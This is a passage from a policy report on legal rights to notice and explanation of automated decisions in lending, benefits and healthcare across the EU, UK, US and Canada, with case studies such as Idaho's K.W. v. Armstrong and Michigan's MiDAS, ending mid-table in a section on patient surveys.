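The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the joint draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. But Rijo notes that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, so the final position could be quite different. Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February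 2027. Parliament can start negotiating with the Council only after that, and the present Article 22 applies until the two agree and the changes take effect.

### Easier to refuse a request?

The right to an explanation depends on Article 15 requests, so changing the rules on those requests could affect the borrower as much as a new Article 22. An organisation can now charge for or refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission would extend this to requests from people who abuse their right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might try to use that to charge or refuse a borrower who mainly wants a car. The change would also be hard to reconcile with a 2023 judgment, *FT v DW*, in which the Court of Justice held that a patient could get a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against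 his dentist.

The June draft from the Council of the EU is more careful. It would require the organisation to show that the person had an "abusive intention", for example because they offered to drop the request in return for some benefit. An honest request from a refused borrower shouldn't meet that test. However, the draft also treats requests made to harm a court case as abusive, and a company that expects a lawsuit might be tempted to put any awkward question in that category. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus*, a German article on the October mandate, that the mandate would make unfounded or excessive requests easier to refuse, but that the Council's press release doesn't specify how much easier.

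The notice requirements would change less. The Commission proposed to exempt organisations from some of Article 13 when people can be expected to know the basic facts already, as when a customer hires a craftsman. The exemption wouldn't apply to organisations that make solely automated decisions. A Council draft from May also excluded employers and public authorities from the exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

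### The AI Act's broader rights

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of the decisions that the GDPR leaves out. Under Article 26(11), an institution that uses certain "high-risk" AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them so. When an institution bases a decision on such a system's output, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

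Both articles apply even when a decision isn't fully automated. A lender would owe the man notice and an explanation even if a loan officer had weighed the score against his payslips. He would also learn something about the human part of the decision, which Article 15 of the GDPR doesn't clearly require the lender to disclose. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give him the same right, so he would still rely on the GDPR if the refusal were fully automated.

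Articles 26(11) and 86 both cover the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include software for assessing creditworthiness and for deciding who gets public benefits. The borrower and the home-care claimant could benefit, but the woman with the chest scan probably can't. Software that reads scans generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act because it is a medical device, and the two articles don't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. The Act sets strict safety requirements for such software but doesn't give her a right to know about it.

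The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU adopted a separate AI omnibus that delayed many of them. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

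Article 26(11) is in one of the delayed sections, so lenders and benefits agencies don't have to give this notice until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* confirms that the deal set a fixed starting date for the right.

Article 86 of the AI Act is in a later chapter that the omnibus apparently did not delay, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. If so, people got the right to ask for an explanation sixteen months before anyone has to tell them that AI was used in a decision about them.

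Even that right may be hard to use for now. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit score legally counts as high-risk before then. The man could reply that Article 86 refers to a list anybody can read, and that the legislators would have postponed this right too if they had wanted to. Both arguments seem plausible, and a court may have to choose between them. The lender might also have trouble explaining the system's role, since the developer doesn't have to supply proper instructions until December 2027.

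### The UK's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its ban on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations in the UK may now make most solely automated decisions without showing that they are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute or covered by explicit consent. They still need a lawful reason to use personal data.

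A British lender that refuses the man automatically must also give him information about the decision, let him respond, let him have a person intervene, and let him contest the result. The duty to give information about a decision already made is clearer than anything in the EU's Article 22, which doesn't list it among its safeguards. But the Act doesn't say that the information must include the reasons, so the man may have to make a separate access request to learn about the logic. British courts can take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and *SCHUFA* into account but needn't follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU.

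The UK has kept a ban close to the old one for decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive data. The home-care agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that supports the decision. It could avoid these conditions by having an official make the final decision, if the official's involvement was meaningful. Under the Act, organisations must consider how far they relied on profiling when they judge whether involvement was meaningful, and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

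## What must a lender tell a refused applicant?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to all refusals, so the man who wanted a car loan has a right to reasons whether a computer, a loan officer or both turned him down. Neither requires the lender to tell him that it used software. American lenders therefore owe an explanation to more people than European lenders do under the GDPR, but the explanation can be much less detailed.

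### What the refusal letter must include

*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must be in writing, name the federal agency that supervises the lender, and state that the law forbids discrimination. It must also either give the specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all this orally.

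The lender must give the applicant its principal reasons for refusing him, and it can't just say that he failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. If the lender used a scoring system to refuse him, the reasons must come from the factors that system scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of his car, because it might puzzle him. If he passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then turned him down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

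The reasons can be short, though. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, a lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at his address for too short a time. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. It provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others.

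Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must generally also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit checks. These factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so they don't satisfy ECOA. An applicant with a good score could still be refused because he earns too little for the loan he wants. A refusal letter may therefore contain two lists, with eight or nine items between them, which the applicant could easily confuse.

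The score disclosure is probably the closest thing in federal lending law to a notice that software was used. The man learns from it that a score counted in the decision, but not whether anyone considered the rest of his file.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Some lenders now use models so complicated that they can't easily tell why they refused an applicant. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular for the agencies that enforce lending law, makes no exception for these lenders. A lender may not use a model if it can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and not understanding its own methods is no defence. The circular also warns that tools that explain a model's decisions afterwards only approximate the model, so a lender using them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

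The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), a later circular, addressed vague reasons. A lender whose model marked an applicant down for his profession probably couldn't write "insufficient projected income", even if it thought people in that profession had poor prospects. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint alleging that the lender CompuCredit reduced limits for customers who spent money at places like pawn shops and night clubs.

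The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says the CFPB will issue guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance less burdensome. It also says the CFPB is reducing enforcement and that companies have no strong reason to rely on non-binding documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

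The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The 2023 circular said it imposed no legal requirements. The official commentary still requires reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored. A lender might now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for a man it refused because of his profession, but that would be hard to reconcile with the commentary. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

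The CFPB changed Regulation B twice in 2026. Its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to refusal letters, but borrowers may now find the letters less useful. In an April rule, in force since 21 July, the CFPB states that ECOA doesn't recognise *disparate impact*, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, without a good business reason. Suppose a lender's model penalises short credit histories and so rejects recent immigrants more often. On the CFPB's reading, an applicant who learns this from his letter could prove discrimination under ECOA only by showing that the lender treated him differently because of his national origin. Two organisations sued on 29 October to overturn this and two other parts of the April rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

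A rule issued in May removed refusal reasons from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, which will make it harder for outsiders to compare those reasons across lenders. The CFPB is also supervising less. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, relays a report that the CFPB would conduct fewer than 70 examinations this year. From 2020 to 2024 it averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year, though that count may include more than examinations. State attorneys general, other federal regulators and borrowers themselves can still enforce ECOA.

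### How lenders get reasons from a model

Suppose the lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 620, and the man scores 590. He lost 40 points for using more than 80% of his credit card limit, and 25 points because his account is less than two years old. Without those deductions he would have scored 655.

The lender gives each factor a *reason code*, which stands for a standard phrase such as "balance too high compared with credit limit". It ranks the factors by how much they hurt the applicant and prints the phrases for the top ones. However, the ranking depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

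The official commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose half of those who barely passed had high card use, compared with a fifth of all applicants, and one in ten in both groups had a new account.

| Factor | Points he lost | Shortfall against applicants who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
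|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 8 = 32 |
| Account age | 25 | 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 | 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 |

The man's main problem is the age of his account if he is compared with applicants who just passed, but his card use if he is compared with all applicants. Both calculations are correct. The lender should list both factors here, since together they explain the refusal. But if it scored thirty factors and listed only four, its choice of method could determine which ones he heard about.

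A machine-learning model may have no table of points. Lenders can instead use *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the score. One common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. In a simple version, the lender starts with a typical applicant's facts, replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how much each change affects the score. The order of the changes can matter, so the method averages the results over every possible order.

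Suppose a model deducts 60 points only when an applicant has both high card use and a new account, and deducts 45 points for a short time in a job. A refused applicant has all three problems. Shapley values split the 60 points equally, so his job ranks first with 45 points, and card use and account age get 30 each. But if the lender calculates the effect of fixing one problem at a time and leaving the other two in place, fixing either his card use or his account age restores 60 points. Fixing his time in the job restores only 45, so his job now ranks last.

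Both methods describe the model accurately. Shapley values divide up the points he lost, while correcting one fact at a time measures what he would gain from fixing a single problem. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method in its commentary, so a lender could pick whichever gives the least embarrassing reasons. A more careful lender could run several methods and review any application on which they disagree.

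### What would have got him the loan?

The man's letter lists his card use and the age of his account, but doesn't indicate which problem to deal with first. He could learn that from a counterfactual explanation of the kind the EU's highest court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590 | Refusal |
| Lower card use | 630 | Approval |
| Older account | 615 | Refusal |
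| Both | 655 | Approval |

If the applicant owes $1,700 on a card with a $2,000 limit, he is using 85% of it. Paying off $100 would bring him down to 80% and get him the loan. If he instead waited for his account to turn two years old, the lender would refuse him again. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell him any of this.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) as a kind of explanation that companies could give whether or not the GDPR required one. They meant it to help people understand a decision, contest it and see what to change.

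Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's facts that would produce the result they want. In a simple form, it searches for altered facts, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the man's real facts, f(x′) for the model's output given the altered facts, and y for the output he wants. The first part is large if the model would still refuse him, and d measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones. The search increases the weight λ until the model's output is close enough to y. To compare dollars with months, the method divides each change by a measure of how much that fact varies between people. The lender has to be able to run the model but doesn't have to understand or publish it.

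A refusal usually has many counterfactuals. If a $5,000 higher salary would add 30 points to the man's score, he could also reach 620 that way. With ten factors, there are ten single changes and 45 pairs. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person.

Some facts are also beyond an applicant's control. The man can only wait for his account to get older. A lender could search only for changes that applicants can make, but this might hide the factors that most deserve a challenge. If a model also lowered his score because of his age, "pay off $100" could be true and useful without revealing the age penalty. A counterfactual therefore works better as an addition to the principal reasons than as a replacement for them.

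Applicants might also game the system. If the card company raised the man's limit to $2,200, his card use would fall to 77% and his score would rise to 630, although he would still owe $1,700. He would get the car loan without becoming more likely to repay it. If many applicants did this, card use would become a worse guide to risk, and the lender might change the scorecard before he applied again. The lender could instead tell people to reduce their debt without publishing the exact threshold, which would limit gaming but make the advice less precise.

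### Would it help to know that a machine decided?

Adding "An automated system made this decision" to the letter wouldn't tell the man to pay off $100, or help him notice that the credit bureau had recorded the wrong limit for his card. The reasons would be the same if a loan officer had added up the scorecard by hand.

The sentence could still help if the scorecard left out something relevant. Perhaps the applicant had used so much of his card limit because he had just paid for an emergency operation, and his employer was about to reimburse him. A loan officer might take this into account. If the applicant knew that nobody had read his file, he would have good reason to ask for a person to review it. But ECOA doesn't entitle him to human review, so the lender can refuse. From January, Colorado's new law will require some lenders to offer human review and describe the software's role.

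He would often gain more from knowing which system the lender used. If three other lenders use the same one, he can expect a similar answer from them and should probably pay down his card before applying. Repeated applications might lower his credit score, since the number of recent credit checks can count against him. A consumer lawyer could also use the system's name to connect his refusal with similar ones elsewhere.

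A lender can both disclose its use of an automated system and give reasons for the refusal, since doing so adds only a sentence to the letter. But an applicant is worse off with a letter that mostly describes the system and leaves the reasons vague than with one that plainly lists two reasons and never mentions the system.

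## What must be disclosed when benefits are denied?

A federal statute requires US lenders to give refused applicants reasons. A benefits agency must give reasons because the Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat continuing benefits as a kind of property. The home-care claimant therefore has a right to a hearing as well as an explanation, which puts her in a stronger position than the borrower.

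### Goldberg v. Kelly

The main case is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. By the time the case reached the Court, the city was sending people a letter with its reasons seven days before stopping their payments and letting them reply in writing. The Court found no fault with the letter but held that the city must hold a hearing before it stopped paying, because a person cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while she appealed.

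Under *Goldberg*, the agency must tell the person in good time why it plans to end her benefit. At the hearing, she must be able to speak to the official who decides, present her own evidence and question the witnesses against her. The official must base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should state the reasons and the evidence behind it. The agency can meet the notice requirement, which is to explain its reasons, without mentioning software.

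Not every cut in benefits requires all this. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that the procedure a person is due depends on what they stand to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

A formula that nobody can explain undermines the whole process. Suppose the agency writes to a claimant that her assessment "produced" thirty hours. She can't prepare her case because she doesn't know which of her needs now counts for less. At the hearing she can question the assessor, who knows what he wrote on the form but not how the software turned it into hours. The hearing officer has no evidence about the formula, so he can only accept its figure or guess at a better one.

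### Idaho's secret budgets

Idaho pays for home and community care for more than 3,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor visits them and records how much help they need with tasks such as eating, dressing and using the toilet. Software then uses the answers to set a budget that caps each person's care. It starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, then made further adjustments.

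In July 2011 the state changed the formula, which had started from $54,965.65, and the software stopped counting a need for help with mobility. Many people's budgets fell that autumn. In its letters, the state told them only that "your individual budget is calculated to be" a certain amount. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them, the state called its reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula.

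This was not a black box. With the list of amounts and two years' assessments, a clerk could have explained most cuts by subtraction.

The claimants sued in 2012. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the letters were probably unconstitutional because they didn't say why budgets had fallen. The state had argued that a lower budget took nothing away, since the person could win the money back on appeal. The court found this illogical, because people need the reasons in order to appeal.

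The trial judge then examined the formula itself. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state started with 3,512 records but built the tool from 733 because so many contained errors or gaps. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. State staff estimated that the tool gave 10–15% of people too little, but they had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished manual review, officials raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, a problem that a clear explanation of each cut would not have fixed.

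Appeals were little help. Hearing officers couldn't raise a budget. Programme managers could if a person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and managers didn't give reasons when they refused. Claimants could look at the booklet in which the assessor had scored them, but they couldn't copy the questions and answers or use the booklet at a hearing. Its publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people prepare their answers. The judge thought the risk of mistakes mattered more, since a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A court order limiting who saw the booklet could protect the publisher.

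The judge also considered people whom a better letter wouldn't help. One care coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the letter, and almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. The judge ordered the state to plan how it would find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. He rejected the state's third attempt at a letter because it let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how.

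The court restored care to the claimants that the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) valued at about $30 million a year. Under a settlement, participants and the public can inspect the formulas. Until there is a new system, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, and the state pays trained helpers to assist with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

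But the new system still wasn't in place in November 2025. The state had chosen a different assessment, whose publisher wouldn't let claimants see the user's manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that hiding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. The state had already missed a June 2022 deadline, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held it in contempt for putting off the launch without asking the court for more time. The trial judge didn't blame the state for choosing that assessment. The claimants' own lawyers had sat on the group that reviewed the options, and nobody had thought to ask about the manual.

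Any agency buying such software could avoid this by asking the seller, before signing, whether claimants will be able to see how it works.

### Arkansas's care hours

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. It sorted people into groups by their assessment answers, and each group got a set number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services has described the algorithm as an objective tool that the federal government expected it to adopt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that the programme served about 8,800 people.

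Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the claimants' lawyers, says that around 100 people came to them for help in a year. Most had been getting 40 or more hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. People whose hours rose had no reason to call a lawyer, so these figures don't describe the whole programme, and the state had published no data on who gained and who lost. The algorithm ran to 16 pages, and the official in charge and his senior staff testified that they didn't understand it. The assessors couldn't tell claimants why their hours had fallen either. The litigation also revealed that the software had left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy.

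A separate federal lawsuit challenged the letters that told people about the cuts. In the better-known case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, seven claimants argued that Arkansas hadn't properly told the public that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgement. A state agency must normally publish a rule and let people comment before adopting it. The claimants said the algorithm had cut care by 43% on average. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

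In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the public notice had been inadequate and barred the algorithm until the state adopted it properly. Within days the state issued an emergency rule that would let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended that rule and found the department in contempt, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

This victory was less secure than the one in Idaho. Griffen's ruling was about how the state had adopted the formula, so the state could lawfully cut people's hours once it followed the right steps. It adopted a new rule, and Griffen lifted his order. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the state's appeal because there was nothing left to decide. Even so, public notice lets outsiders check a formula before it is used, which an individual letter can't do. If the state had published the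 16 pages first, a doctor or a disability group could have pointed out that diabetes was missing before anybody lost care.

### Accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and accused people of crimes. From October 2013 its system, MiDAS, compared claimants' files with employers' records and treated many mismatches as fraud. Like the Australian welfare system, it averaged earnings, in this case across a quarter, so someone who had lost her job could appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

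The system sent her a questionnaire asking, in effect, whether she had lied on purpose. The questionnaire often went to an online account she had stopped checking, and she had ten days to answer. If she didn't, the system could issue a fraud finding against her with no official involved. The letter that followed accused her of intentionally misleading the agency, but didn't tell her what the system had compared or how it had inferred her intention. She then had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

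The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed some of the victims to sue officials and a contractor for violating due process, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another case. A letter stating "an automated system made this finding" would have been a useful warning, but these people still wouldn't have known that the mistake was in the averaging.

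The Dutch government's fraud system, SyRI, combined records from several public bodies on matters such as work, benefits, debts and housing to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Officials then decided whether to investigate. The government deliberately kept the risk model and the facts that counted against people secret, and it had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but they objected that neither they nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked, whether it discriminated, or whether it intruded more than necessary. The government claimed that the model was simple but couldn't prove it, because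 it wouldn't show the model to the court.

The Dutch court found SyRI's secrecy unlawful at an earlier stage than *Goldberg* addressed, when the state was only deciding whom to suspect. A flag in SyRI took nothing away from anybody, so American due process might not have applied at all.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Private insurers also decide on public benefits. Many Americans get Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65, through companies such as UnitedHealth. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the estimates to cut off care against doctors' advice.

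UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson said that staff use the tool "as a guide" to what help a patient may need, and base coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the patient's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The dispute is therefore about whether the tool materially influenced those decisions. The strongest public evidence for the families is a report by the news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so if staff had to meet that target, the tool was much more than a guide.

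In 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. This resembles the old cases about a substituted surgeon, except that here the company had stated in writing who would decide.

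No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, called the case a "putative" class action, meaning that no judge had yet approved it as a claim on behalf of all affected members. The order required UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents the families had requested in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May the court gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether the case should proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence against damages for the amount members allegedly overpaid for their plans (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). The court's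 *Scheduling Order* (2025) allowed work on expert evidence for a trial to run until April 2027, but the court has since postponed parts of that schedule.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) criticises viral posts that presented the lawsuit as breaking news about an AI with a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the families' complaint and describes denials that were appealed, and patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical.

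A patient in such a plan gets a letter at least two days before her nursing home coverage ends, and a detailed explanation if she appeals. Neither has to mention a prediction tool, so the public learned of the tool's role from journalists and a lawsuit rather than from anything the insurer sent to patients.

Several states have since limited the use of AI in coverage denials:

- California has required since 2025 that a physician or other qualified professional, not an AI tool, decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. The tool must take account of the patient's own history.
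- Texas bars companies that review claims from using automated systems to make such denials, even partly.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Nebraska bars AI from being the sole basis for a denial and makes reviewers disclose that they use it.

Most of these laws regulate who makes the decision and leave the patient no better informed. They also generally don't apply to the Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case, which federal law governs. A state regulator enforcing them will have the same difficulty proving a case as the families in Minnesota.

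### What governments require of themselves

Lawsuits come after the harm, but Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom have also given government departments standing duties to disclose or control their use of AI.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels, based on how seriously it could affect people and how reversible the effects are. Higher levels carry more duties. At the lowest level, a web page explaining common results can be enough. At the top two, the department must publish a description of how the system works, send an explanation whenever a benefit is denied, and have a person make the final decision.

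This is probably the best design of the three, because it covers both notice and explanation and still applies when an official signs the decision. Its weak point is compliance. Departments score their own systems and have published only a few dozen completed questionnaires, while a federal register launched in late 2025 lists about 400 AI systems. Many of those systems don't make decisions about people, so the gap doesn't prove that departments are breaking the rules, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they are. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave older systems until June 2026 to meet the new version.

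In 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, in some cases, to let people opt out. Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced that guidance in April 2025, drops both requirements. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on a person's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them and, where appropriate, offer human review and an appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. A person may therefore have a right to appeal an AI-assisted decision even though no one has to tell her that AI was involved.

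The UK relies on a public register. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record for each significant algorithmic tool, setting out what it does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, though more have followed. The records are useful to journalists and researchers, but departments don't send them to the people affected. A claimant would have to know that the register exists, find the right tool and guess that it was used in her case.

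None of the three would help the home-care claimant much. M-25-21 covers federal agencies, but states run Medicaid home care. The Canadian directive doesn't cover the provinces, which run most home care in Canada, and the compulsory part of the British scheme doesn't cover local councils, which run most of it in England.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies most often resist disclosure when they are looking for fraud. If people know what the software checks for, dishonest claimants can avoid detection. The Dutch government gave this reason for keeping SyRI's model secret. In 2024, the UK's welfare department released an analysis showing that software used to select benefit claims for fraud checks picked some age, disability, marital status and nationality groups more often than it should. The department did not say which ones, partly because fraudsters might use the information.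 Justice Black raised a related worry in his *Goldberg* dissent, that the ruling would leave the government "helpless" to stop paying people who had never been entitled to benefits.

The argument has some force. If an agency announces that it checks every claim with more than $5,000 in unexplained deposits, some people will keep theirs just below that amount. An organised gang that files claims under stolen identities would also benefit from knowing which ages and nationalities attract the least suspicion.

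But it supports much less secrecy than agencies have claimed. The formulas in Idaho and Arkansas measured need rather than detecting fraud, and an assessor who visits in person can check whether somebody is able to dress herself. The Idaho booklet's publisher worried about coached answers, but the judge still thought claimants had to be able to use the booklet.

Even in fraud cases, an agency can usually explain an accusation without publishing the model. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 are cheating. The other 900 need to know the alleged fact, such as "you earned $2,600 in weeks when you claimed benefits", and where it came from, so they can show that they earned the money earlier. They don't need to know the threshold that triggered the flag. The 100 already know what they earned, but they might learn which records the agency checks, and some might arrange to be paid in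 cash next time. Sparing 900 people a false accusation seems worth that modest risk.

An agency has a fair case for not disclosing how it chooses whom to investigate while an investigation is under way. But once it proposes to take away someone's benefits, *Goldberg* requires it to disclose the evidence against that person. By then, an investigator should have found enough evidence to support the decision without relying on the AI system's flag.

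Some details will still be too sensitive to give to claimants, but a court or an independent auditor can inspect them in private. The Idaho judge proposed this kind of restricted access, and the EU's highest court chose a similar solution for trade secrets in credit scoring. The Dutch government lost its case partly because it wouldn't show its model even to the judges.

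## How do patients react when told about AI?

In most experiments, hearing about AI lowers trust in the doctor, but the size of the drop depends a lot on what the software does and what the doctor says about it. A doctor might keep quiet about using AI to avoid losing patients' trust, though surveys show that most people want to know.

### What people say they want

In June 2026, Yam and colleagues asked 3,488 US adults how important it was for providers to tell them about using AI in their care. Most (72%) said it was extremely or very important, while 7% said it was not too important or not important at all. When asked about particular tasks, 81% said a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis. Fewer said so for taking notes during an appointment (72%), ordering prescription refills (64%) and scheduling a visit (56%).

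A majority therefore wants notice even of clerical uses, which is close to the any-use test, under which all 1,000 scan patients would get a notice. About 63% would also like more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% are comfortable with the say they have. But most people don't know of any AI use in their own care, so they were describing their preferences about something they had never knowingly experienced.

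*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,021 US adults in mid-2023. When asked whether it was important to be notified about AI in their care, 62.7% answered "very true" and 4.8% "not at all true", and the average was 3.39 on a four-point scale. People in an earlier survey with the same scale also wanted notice about other matters, though slightly less strongly, with averages of 3.15 for the use of their health information and 3.13 for their blood and tissue samples.

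Older people wanted notice more than younger ones, and White respondents wanted it more than Black respondents. Yam and colleagues found a similar racial difference in 2026 for scans, diagnoses and lab results. The difference is surprising because Black patients may have more to lose from software that developers tested mostly on other people. Perhaps some patients who distrust hospitals doubt that a notice would help them.

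Respondents in both surveys could say they wanted more information without having to give up part of a short appointment for it, or to choose between hearing about the software and hearing more about their treatment. Their answers are good evidence that people want to be told, but not that they would do anything differently afterwards.

### Doctors who say they use AI

Several experiments now cast some doubt on Hatherley's suggestion that people who distrust algorithms may still trust a doctor who uses one.

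Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group's advertisement didn't mention AI. The other three groups read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis and treatment, respectively. Everyone then rated the doctor on five-point scales.

| What the advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
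|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
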